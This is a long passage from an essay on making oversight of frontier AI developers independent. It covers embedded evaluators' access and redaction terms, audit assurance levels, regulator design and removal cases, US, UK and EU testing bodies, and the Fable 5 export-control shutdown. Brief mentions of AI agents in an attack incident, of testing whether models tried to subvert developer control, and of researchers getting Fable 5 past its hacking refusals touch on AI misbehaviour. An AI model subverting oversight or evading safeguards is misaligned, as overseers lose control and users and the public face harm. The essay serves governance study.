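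OpenAI's fuller position that month was more guarded. It wanted developers and evaluators to agree on scope and access before any testing, and developers to be able to protect sensitive information. This is hard to reconcile with Altman's pledge, since employees do not normally have to negotiate which questions they may ask before they start work.

Later in September, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that includes independent evaluation as one of four safety measures. Trump called it "morally binding". The accord has no rules on how the evaluations should work, so a company could probably comply with a brief review on terms it chooses.

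In their open letter, the evaluators tried to set a minimum standard. By October, more than 200 researchers had signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind today's AI. Besides the limits on commercial ties, they called for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation.

The letter does not bind the companies, and evaluators need the companies' permission to do the work. A shared minimum could still help evaluators negotiate, because a group that rejects poor terms is less likely to lose the work to a rival if its rivals will reject those terms too. That advantage disappears once a few groups accept less.

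### Who edits the report

As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators published, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, one of the sources said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

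Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

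Anthropic's rule for newcomers has a practical reason, since a new firm may not recognise trade secrets. But it also works like a probationary period, because a firm that wants to publish freely must first write reports that Anthropic is willing to approve, and it knows this while writing them. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators value their privileged access but "know that it comes at a cost".

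By the middle of October, Anthropic had given a six-person team from METR employee-level access. Security specialists quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* mostly welcomed this. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs also welcomed it, but warned that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expected the team to spend most of its time keeping up with the reading that employee-level access brings, which would limit the value of that access. Anthropic had compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners, and Krell pointed out that large banks have whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff.

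### What OpenAI agreed to in November

On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with four groups. The company linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* noted. It did not mention Altman's pledge.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment was narrower than the survey METR had proposed. According to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, METR had written in October that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. METR and OpenAI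 had not settled the scope of a second assessment, which concerns OpenAI's monitoring.

Transluce is examining the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training. It hopes to return for about eight weeks in early 2027, when it would also study how the results affect release decisions. If it disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can appeal to the company's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), or go directly to the committee. Even with company directors on the SSC, this right of appeal is better than leaving every dispute to management.

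Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some of what it learns, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. thezvi thought this looked a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it adds little outside oversight.

Apollo's agreement is the easiest to compare with what Altman and OpenAI had said in September.

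| | Position in September | Apollo's terms in November |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Access like an employee's | Agreed claims, models and periods only |
| Duration | Continuing | Four months, for a team of six |
| Contact with staff | Access like an employee's | Employees whom OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest names |
| Redaction | "Editorial independence" | OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
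| Attestation | Evaluators control their findings | Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI agreed not to withhold information merely because it might make the company look bad.

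The attestation rule has a sensible purpose, because employees can be mistaken and one person's casual remark is poor evidence. But it also gives OpenAI a say over the most important testimony, which concerns things nobody wrote down. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Sydney Von Arx told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators, and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. "Employee-level" access is a loose standard because companies often restrict what their own staff can see. METR's wording is better because it compares the evaluator with an employee doing similar research.

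A larger gap is that none of the four assessments would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as thezvi pointed out. An evaluator who examines only models and training data might learn a lot about the agents in the Hugging Face attack without asking who let the tests resume after the server crash.

### Apollo's complaint

The arrangement with Apollo led to a dispute within three weeks. In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote publicly that OpenAI was not giving the access it had promised and was treating part of one model's training as the entire scope of the assessment. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) also reports the reply of Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, who said Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. Chen was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence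 decisions during continuing talks. He said the evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more.

Neither of them publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't yet tell who is right. But the disputed limit would matter a great deal for the claims Apollo is supposed to test. One claim is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control. Evidence from a single training run could disprove this but could not establish it for other runs. Another claim is that models have not attempted subversion while employees were using them. Training records contain little about such use. Nightingale, Von Arx's group, expected Apollo to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

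An inconclusive report would embarrass OpenAI only if readers understood why it was inconclusive. Otherwise, a headline saying that evaluators "found no evidence" of subversion could reassure them. Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work guards against this.

Meinke's complaint is also some evidence that Apollo is independent in practice, because Apollo objected publicly while it still needed OpenAI's cooperation for the rest of the pilot.

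### Three dismissals

Evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. By late November OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers closely involved with METR's report on Hugging Face. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason was that they had shared information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration.

Mikita Balesni, one of the three, wrote of seeing outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI for small improvements in access during the week of the departure. Balesni asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised continued, employee-like access, and said nobody had a good answer. All three researchers saw the November agreements as a retreat from that promise that made it easy for OpenAI to hide things.

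Both accounts could be true, since someone can ask an awkward question and also break a confidentiality rule. Companies have to be able to enforce such rules. thezvi took no position on whether the dismissals were justified, but thought they might make other employees more wary of helping outsiders.

Even if OpenAI acted fairly, employees who are unsure what they may tell evaluators now know that saying too much can lose them their jobs, and they will probably say less than they are allowed to. The pressure is greater because Apollo's formal conversations are on the record and OpenAI chooses who takes part. Clear written rules on what employees may tell evaluators, and protection for those who make honest mistakes, would help more than a general promise of openness.

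### Secrecy and suppression

Companies have good reasons to keep some things out of a public report, since a competitor could copy a training method and a criminal could use a detailed account of a security weakness. An opinion column in Financial Express distinguishes protecting technical details from protecting a company from embarrassment. On this view, a developer may challenge errors and point out dangerous details, but the evaluator's conclusion should still appear.

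Deciding what to redact is harder when the same fact is both a trade secret and evidence of risk. OpenAI, for example, redacted information about how it trained the main model in the Hugging Face attack. The training method may be commercially valuable, but readers would also want to know it to judge whether the behaviour could recur in other models. One columnist suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise could decide what to leave out, which the developer usually decides now.

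A disclosed redaction gives readers some information even though they can't see what is missing. Suppose 20 of every 100 reports contain something seriously damaging. The developer redacts 12 of those 20, along with 24 of the 80 harmless reports to protect trade secrets. A reader who learns that a report has redactions should put the chance that it contains something damaging at 12 in 36, or one in three. The chance is 8 in 64, or one in eight, for a report without redactions. If the evaluator isn't allowed to disclose redactions, readers can only assume one in five for every report, and a developer that redacts nothing gets no credit for it.

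These figures are invented, and the result depends on how much more often the developer redacts bad news. If it redacted harmless and damaging reports equally often, readers couldn't infer from a redaction which kind they had. The evaluator's own statement is therefore very useful. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had seen the missing material and could tell readers whether it was important to their conclusions. Readers then have to rely on the investigators' word instead of guessing at the developer's motives.

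Some tests can protect confidential material without giving the developer any control over the findings. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Both sides first approved the code. The encrypted test questions and the model then went into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer system. The enclave hid the model from AVERI and the questions from Google, which might otherwise have trained on them. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

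An enclave suits a fixed list of questions better than an open-ended investigation. The team at OpenAI had to ask for missing records, follow unexpected leads and question the people who had compiled the data, none of which an enclave could have done for them.

### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) proposes a scale for how much confidence an audit deserves. Its contributors include staff of AVERI, Apollo, METR and Transluce, who would benefit from a larger market for audits, but some of their own work could merit only modest confidence on this scale.

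The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. At the higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the whole organisation, including its safety decisions. At level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper describes level 1 as the best of current practice and recommends it as a starting point for all developers of the most advanced AI. For the leading developers, it sets a near-term goal of level 2, at which auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's statements. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

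The Hugging Face investigation had some features of a higher level of assurance, such as the random check on missing transcripts. But the investigators still relied on OpenAI's unverified statements on several points. They also could not examine the company's conduct, so even excellent evidence about the agents would not have raised the level of assurance about OpenAI as an organisation.

Under the paper's rules on independence, which also cover money, auditors should choose their own criteria and be able to change the scope when they find something unexpected. Companies should get a chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. Audit findings should also expire when the facts behind them change, which could happen within weeks for a model still in training.

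Brundage and colleagues also want standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't shop around for a favourable auditor. OpenAI's four agreements differ in length, access and purpose, partly because the tasks differ. But negotiating each agreement separately also lets a developer point to the least demanding contract when another evaluator asks for more. Standard terms would remove that argument and make evaluators' reports easier to compare.

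Under the paper's proposal, auditors could publish a redacted version of their report, provided that the full report goes to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. A board can act on findings that the public never sees, but it shares the company's interest in keeping bad news private. A regulator with both versions could check whether the company had removed anything besides secrets.

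## Regulators and state testing institutes

Regulators can have a legal right to unredacted reports, which evaluators invited by a company have to negotiate for. They can also fine companies or take them to court. But AI regulators need protection both from politicians, who appoint them, fund them and write the laws they enforce, and from the companies they regulate, which usually understand the technology better than they do.

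### How governments design an independent regulator

Congress created the first modern independent agency in the United States, the Interstate Commerce Commission, in 1887. Later agencies had some or all of the features below.

| Feature | Lever of dependence | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Several members instead of one head | Appointment | A controller has to win over a majority |
| Fixed terms that end in different years | Appointment | A new president cannot fill every seat at once |
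| Removal only for cause | Removal | Disagreement over policy is not enough to dismiss a member |
| Money from fees or the body's own income | Pay and budget | Legislators cannot punish a decision in the next yearly budget |
| Limits on moving to and from industry | Pay | Officials have less reason to please a future employer |
| Court review | Removal and mandate | A judge can reinstate a member or enforce the limits of the body's powers |

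The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has most of these features. Its seven governors serve 14-year terms, one of which ends every two years, so a president fills only two seats in a four-year term unless someone leaves early. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, has five members with seven-year terms. A president can expect to fill about three of those seats, a majority, in four years.

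The features that make a regulator independent also depend on one another. The Federal Reserve funds the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau up to a legal cap, so Congress does not vote on the bureau's budget each year. But the president can dismiss the bureau's single director. In February 2025 a new acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. Congress cut the cap by nearly half that July.

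Limits on changing jobs are usually modest. A senior examiner who leaves a US banking agency must wait a year before working for a bank they examined.

This design does little to help the regulator get information or publish it. Other laws have to give the regulator the right to enter premises, demand documents and publish its findings, and these rights matter at least as much for AI.

### From Humphrey's Executor to Trump v. Slaughter

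In 1933 Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, an FTC commissioner, over policy differences. The law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Humphrey died the next year, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the restriction on removal, reasoning that the commission's work was more like a legislature's or a court's than the executive's. Congress later created dozens of agencies on the same pattern.

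Donald Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025 without alleging any misconduct. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld Slaughter's dismissal six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), overruling *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), which had allowed Congress to protect FTC members from dismissal without cause. The majority held that the FTC uses executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them, and that the president must be able to dismiss anyone who uses that power. More than two dozen other agencies had similar protections, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Supreme Court expands presidential power by allowing firing of trade commissioner* (2026).

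Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the other parts of a commission's design weaken when its members have no protection from removal. A president can get around a party-balance rule by firing every member from the other party, and can end a seven-year term at any time. Enough dismissals could leave a commission with only its chair.

On the same day, the Court ruled the other way in the case of Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to remove over allegations of mortgage fraud. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the justices voted five to four to uphold the governors' protection and let Cook stay in office while the case continued, because the president had not given her proper notice and a hearing. They did not decide whether he had good cause. Slaughter had already been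 out of office for about nine months when she lost, because the Court had let her dismissal take effect in September 2025. Even an official who eventually wins such a case cannot use the powers of the office in the meantime unless a judge keeps them in the job.

The majority justified the exception by comparing the Federal Reserve to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which the early republic had kept free of presidential control. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined the majority in *Slaughter*, saw a "serious tension" between the two decisions. An AI regulator would struggle to justify a similar exception by pointing to a precedent from the 1790s.

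The *Slaughter* majority left some room for protecting the members of bodies that use no executive power from dismissal, and it contrasted the power to sue with powers to investigate and inform. Congress could therefore probably protect the members of an institute that only tests AI models and reports to Congress. If Congress also let the institute block a model's release, the president could probably dismiss its members at will. Even a power to force developers to let the institute in might count as executive. The ruling does not bind the states, which can still create commissions whose members are protected from dismissal.

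Congress can also require a minimum number of members to be present before an agency acts, or a supermajority vote that needs support from the minority party, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). These rules make it harder for an agency to act, so they don't restrain a president who wants it to do nothing. The National Labor Relations Board could not decide cases for most of 2025 because dismissals had left it with too few members, and an AI agency in that position could not veto a dangerous release.

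### The case for political control

Besides its legal theory, the Court's majority argued that voters can punish a president for a bad regulator only if the president is responsible for what the regulator does. When power is spread among officials nobody can dismiss, each can blame the others, which was Thomas Paine's complaint about the British constitution. The majority also doubted that protecting an agency from the president keeps politics out of it. It quoted a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now a justice and one of the dissenters, in which she argued that such an agency tends to come under the influence of Congress instead.

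Secure tenure also protects regulators who have grown too close to an industry, whereas a president who can dismiss them can appoint replacements. An elected leader may also be better placed to decide how much risk from AI a country should accept for the sake of faster medical research or an advantage over China, since technical knowledge alone cannot settle that question.

The dissenters replied that accountability to the president is only one value among several. They worried that a president could use regulators against political enemies and to do favours for allies. They also pointed out that the old FTC was already subject to political control. The president chose its chair and influenced its budget, and its priorities changed noticeably from one administration to the next.

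The two sides mostly disagree about which failure is more likely, a regulator that ignores the public or a president who misuses the regulator. For decisions about individual companies, the dissenters seem to have the better argument. A president can set general policy on AI risk, and answer to voters for it, without choosing which developer's model to block. Voters will also find it hard to judge a single decision if the evidence for it is secret.

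### Capture by industry: the Boeing 737 MAX

A regulator is captured when it comes to serve the industry it oversees. Bribery can cause this, but so can dependence on the industry's knowledge and staff.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft makers do much of the work of certifying their own planes. At Boeing, selected employees checked designs on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid them and managed their careers. The FAA had good reason to delegate, since it could not hire enough engineers to check everything itself, and flying became much safer during the decades when it did so.

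Boeing equipped the 737 MAX with software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, a delay the pilot found could be catastrophic. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that at least four Boeing employees acting for the FAA had known of this result, and found no evidence that any of them had told the agency. Boeing later made the software more powerful, but the FAA staff who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know this when they agreed to leave MCAS out of the manual. Two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

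In a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure. The FAA's own managers had also sided with Boeing against agency engineers who wanted better protection for the plane's rudder cables. Both problems could arise without anyone at the FAA taking money from Boeing.

Congress changed the law in December 2020 to require FAA approval of the people a manufacturer picks to act on the FAA's behalf. The manufacturer now has less control over who is appointed, but it still pays them. AI regulators face a harder version of this problem. The FAA had decades of experience with aircraft and agreed standards, while AI developers run most of the tests on their own models and largely decide what counts as a pass.

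### The US testing centre

The US government's main body for testing advanced AI is a small centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and cannot compel access or stop a release.

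People outside CAISI control all five levers. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published by Transformer, attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, Burns's former employer. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). CAISI is unlikely to withstand outside pressure while its acting head also runs a much larger institute.

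The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bipartisan House bill would write the center into law and give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks it will need closer to $100 million. A law would make the center harder to abolish, but the president could still choose and dismiss its head.

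In June 2026 the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, Transformer reported. This removed its main way of influencing releases. Two former officials told the Associated Press (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026) that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought working closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money.

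That second view is reasonable, because the centre's distance from power has not helped it. Transformer found that the centre's staff were among the best technical experts in Washington, but that neither the government nor the companies had to listen to them.

### Britain and the European Union

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the government's science and technology department, which appoints its leaders and funds it. It has no legal power to enter a company or stop a release. Formally, it is no more independent than its American counterpart. Ministers can change its remit without asking Parliament, as they did in February 2025, when they renamed it from the AI Safety Institute and moved its work away from bias.

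Even so, the British institute has had more influence than the American centre. Its budget is almost six times as large according to Transformer, or about eight times according to the Associated Press, and it has more than three times the staff. Transformer noted that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses that the British institute had found and none from the American centre. The British institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

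The British example suggests that a testing body can benefit from being close to political leaders who want to hear what it finds. But a different prime minister could cut the institute's budget or stop it from publishing as easily as the Trump administration stopped CAISI. Developers could also refuse it access, although they have a reason to cooperate while its testers keep finding faults they missed.

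The EU AI Office has far more legal power. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which appoints its head and funds it from the EU budget. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, and can test the models itself or have independent experts test them. It can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can challenge a fine in the EU's courts.

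The EU's AI Office can examine models and take them off the market, but developers do not need its approval before a release. The office also lacks the standard protections for a regulator. The AI Act requires national authorities to act independently, but the AI Office has no board or fixed terms of its own. The commissioners above it also want to build up a European AI industry, and they negotiate trade with the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, but a commissioner might still hesitate to recall an American model during trade talks.

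### California, New York and new audit laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office. The attorney general enforces it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Voters elect the attorney general, so neither the governor nor the president can dismiss him, though the legislature controls his budget. He can subpoena documents, but SB 53 does not authorize him to test models or stop a release.

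New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, relies on an elected attorney general, who can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. The governor appoints the department's head with the state senate's consent, and the department covers most of its costs by charging the firms it supervises. The legislature originally passed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed it.

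The state fines are small for large AI developers. New York's maximum for a repeated violation is $3 million, while the largest EU fine for a developer with $20 billion in annual sales would be $600 million. The state laws also rely on frameworks that the developers write themselves, so a company with a vague framework has fewer specific commitments to violate.

| Body | Who appoints its leaders | Who pays | Can it compel access? | Can it stop a release? |
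|---|---|---|---|---|
| US testing centre (CAISI, now CAISSI) | Commerce Department, subject to the White House | Congress | No | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Science and technology department | The same department | No | No |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | EU budget | Yes, to documents and models | Yes, through the Commission |
| California attorney general, under SB 53 | Voters | State legislature | Documents only | No |
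| New York attorney general and AI office, under the RAISE Act | Voters; the governor for the department | State legislature; charges on supervised firms | Documents only | No |

Neither state law requires developers to hire an outside auditor. An early version of SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, but California's legislators removed the requirement. The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for independent outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions. At the federal level, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. The bill would require independent audits, according to *Five questions the US government should answer* in Tech Policy Press. Its value would depend largely on who chooses and pays the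 auditors.

A federal law might also weaken the states. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI has proposed writing California's, New York's and Illinois's AI safety laws into federal law, strengthening CAISI, and barring the states from making their own rules. Companies would then follow one set of rules instead of several. But if federal officials alone enforced those rules, the president would gain control over enforcement that now belongs to elected state officials.

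### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests, while NIST is only consulted. The order states that it does not require licensing.

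Ten days later, on a Friday afternoon, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive that used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The government was apparently concerned about a way around Fable's safeguards. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* says that researchers at Amazon had reportedly got the model to perform hacking tasks it was supposed to refuse. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replied that the method had exposed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed. A White House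 official said anonymously that export controls were a last resort after hours of "begging" the company to cooperate. Outsiders could not judge which side was right because the government published neither the order nor its evidence.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations.

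Within hours, the government had taken a leading model away from its users against the developer's wishes. The public record shows nothing comparable from Anthropic's trust, OpenAI's safety committee or the outside evaluators. If the model had been as dangerous as officials feared, a commission that needed weeks to hold a hearing would have been too slow. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants it to do so through a clear and fair process set out in law.

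The officials who used this power were independent of Anthropic but not of the president. Transformer attributed the decision to a struggle for influence among people with access to him, including his chief of staff, the Treasury secretary, a former AI adviser and several business leaders. CAISI had apparently tested the model days earlier, but its findings seem to have had little influence. Business leaders with access to the president could use such a power against a competitor, so political control can itself lead to capture by industry.

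Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had designated it a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls" Directive* noted speculation that the government was singling the company out. Nobody has shown that this was the motive, but because the order was secret, the government could not dispel the suspicion.

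Court review offered little protection, although an earlier Just Security article had predicted that judges would quickly stop any compulsory permit scheme with no basis in law. The order most likely had a basis in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence. The Act exempts most such decisions from the usual law on court review. A company with its main products offline also has a strong reason to settle before a judge can rule.

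On 26 June OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing. The think tank opposes the administration, but its case here is strong. OpenAI had no published legal duty to wait, but it had just seen what could happen to a company the government considered uncooperative.

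The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, so a company that had not seen it could not show that officials had broken its rules. Smaller developers were unhappy that it was kept private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). In mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

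### Restraints on an emergency power

The Atlantic Council's proposals would keep the power to act quickly but make it harder to misuse. CAISI would review models, and the Commerce Department could restrict one only after CAISI issued a written finding. A finding of broad, continuing harm would go to Congress within 48 hours, and an emergency order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it.

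The 30-day limit would not have affected Fable 5, which was back after 19 days. The written finding might have had more effect, because officials would have had to show members of Congress why this model was more dangerous than others already on sale. But the president could replace a CAISI director who refused to sign one. The Center for American Progress also wants guaranteed access to the courts, which would give judges with permanent tenure part of the decision.

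The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if what they share could lead to a ban. A legal duty to share would address this better than a promise of leniency, but CAISI cannot impose such a duty.

Trahan, who also co-sponsored a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee AI, "where it can be seen and questioned". After *Slaughter*, the president could probably dismiss the head of such an agency at any time. But if the law required the agency to publish its findings, the public could compare them with what the president did next.

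## Testing independence in practice

Economists and political scientists have spent decades trying to measure formal independence and independence in practice, first for central banks and then for the agencies that regulate electricity, medicines and financial markets. The overseers of AI developers are too few and too new to study with the same statistics, but anyone judging their independence will face the same problems.

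### Scoring the rules

Politicians who control a central bank may push it to keep interest rates low before an election, which tends to raise prices later. Economists therefore expected countries with independent central banks to have lower inflation. To test this, Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, scored the central bank laws of up to 72 countries between 1950 and 1989. They scored 16 features of each law from 0 to 1, including the governor's term, who settles policy disputes, and how much the bank may lend to the government. The limits on lending made up half of the total score.

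By law, the central banks of industrial and developing countries were about equally independent. In the 1980s Argentina's bank scored 0.40 for legal independence and Japan's only 0.18, although Argentina had some of the highest inflation in the world and Japan's prices rose by about 3% a year.

*The Formal Independence of Regulators* (Gilardi, 2005) applied a similar method to 106 regulators in 17 Western European countries and seven sectors. The index averages five scores: the status of the agency's head, the status of its board, its relationship with government and parliament, its control over its own money and organisation, and its regulatory powers. The head's term scores 1 if it is longer than eight years and 0.4 if it is four years. The rules on dismissal score 1 if nobody can dismiss the head and 0 if the appointer can do so at will. No regulator scored more than 0.83 overall. About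 a fifth scored 0, because a ministry regulated the sector itself.

These scores depend on the researcher's view of which rules matter and how much. In *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, Hanretty and Koop collected data on 175 regulators and used a statistical model to see which rules tend to occur together. Gilardi had scored an agency 0 on appointment if one or two ministers appointed its head and 1 if its own board did. Hanretty and Koop found that the method of appointment did not fit the pattern of the other protections, and left it out of their measure.

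Averaging separate scores also misses how one rule can change the effect of another. On Gilardi's scale, a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) would score 1 for being chosen by colleagues, 0.2 for having a one-year term and 0 for being eligible for reappointment more than once, an average of 0.4. But a short term threatens independence mainly when the controller decides on reappointment, and here the other trustees decide.

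### Counting departures

Cukierman and colleagues also measured independence in practice by counting how often each central bank changed its governor. Argentina's governor had a legal term of four years, but by tradition offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed, and governors lasted about 13 months on average. Across all the countries, the length of the legal term explained only about 7% of the variation in turnover.

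In developing countries, inflation was higher where central bank governors changed more often, but it had no clear link with the bank's legal independence. The link with turnover is hard to interpret, because governments may also dismiss governors for letting prices rise. In industrial countries, inflation was lower where the law gave the bank more independence. VoxEU's *Central bank independence and transparency* later retested the 1992 data alongside newer figures and found the relationship between independence and inflation weak or absent.

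Low turnover is the more serious problem, because a governor who always obeys the government may also stay a long time. West Germany and Britain each changed their central bank governor about once every ten years, so turnover alone would make the two banks look equally independent. But the British government still set interest rates itself. Cukierman and colleagues also surveyed specialists in 23 countries, whose answers gave West Germany's bank an independence score of 1.00 and Britain's 0.64.

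### Whether formal rules predict behaviour

*De facto independence after delegation* (Maggetti, 2007) compared the formal rules on independence with practice at 16 European regulators, and concluded that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. The evidence on practice included how often people moved between the regulator and politics or industry, how often the regulator was in contact with politicians or industry, and who influenced its budget.

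*The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) plotted the same 16 regulators' formal independence against their independence from politicians in practice. Formal independence explained about 5% of the differences in practice. Germany's financial regulator was more independent than its rules suggested, and Sweden's was less. However, 16 cases are too few to rule out a real effect. The best estimate was that full formal independence, compared with none, would raise the score for practice by 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the margin of error ran from well below 0 to more than 1.

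*Shall the law set them free?* (Hanretty and Koop, 2012) found a more encouraging result in a larger sample of 321 chief executives at 87 regulators in 17 countries. It measured how long chief executives stayed in office and how often a new one arrived within six months of a change of government. Regulators with stronger legal protection did better on these measures, but the effect was modest. Respect for the rule of law mattered about twice as much. For its financial regulator to be as independent as Germany's, Greece would have needed both some of the strongest formal protections in the sample and as much respect for the rule of law as Norway.

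This finding is somewhat fragile. The simple correlation between legal protection and independence in practice was close to zero, and the link appeared only when Hanretty and Koop allowed for other differences between the countries. It also weakened when they counted new arrivals over nine or twelve months instead of six.

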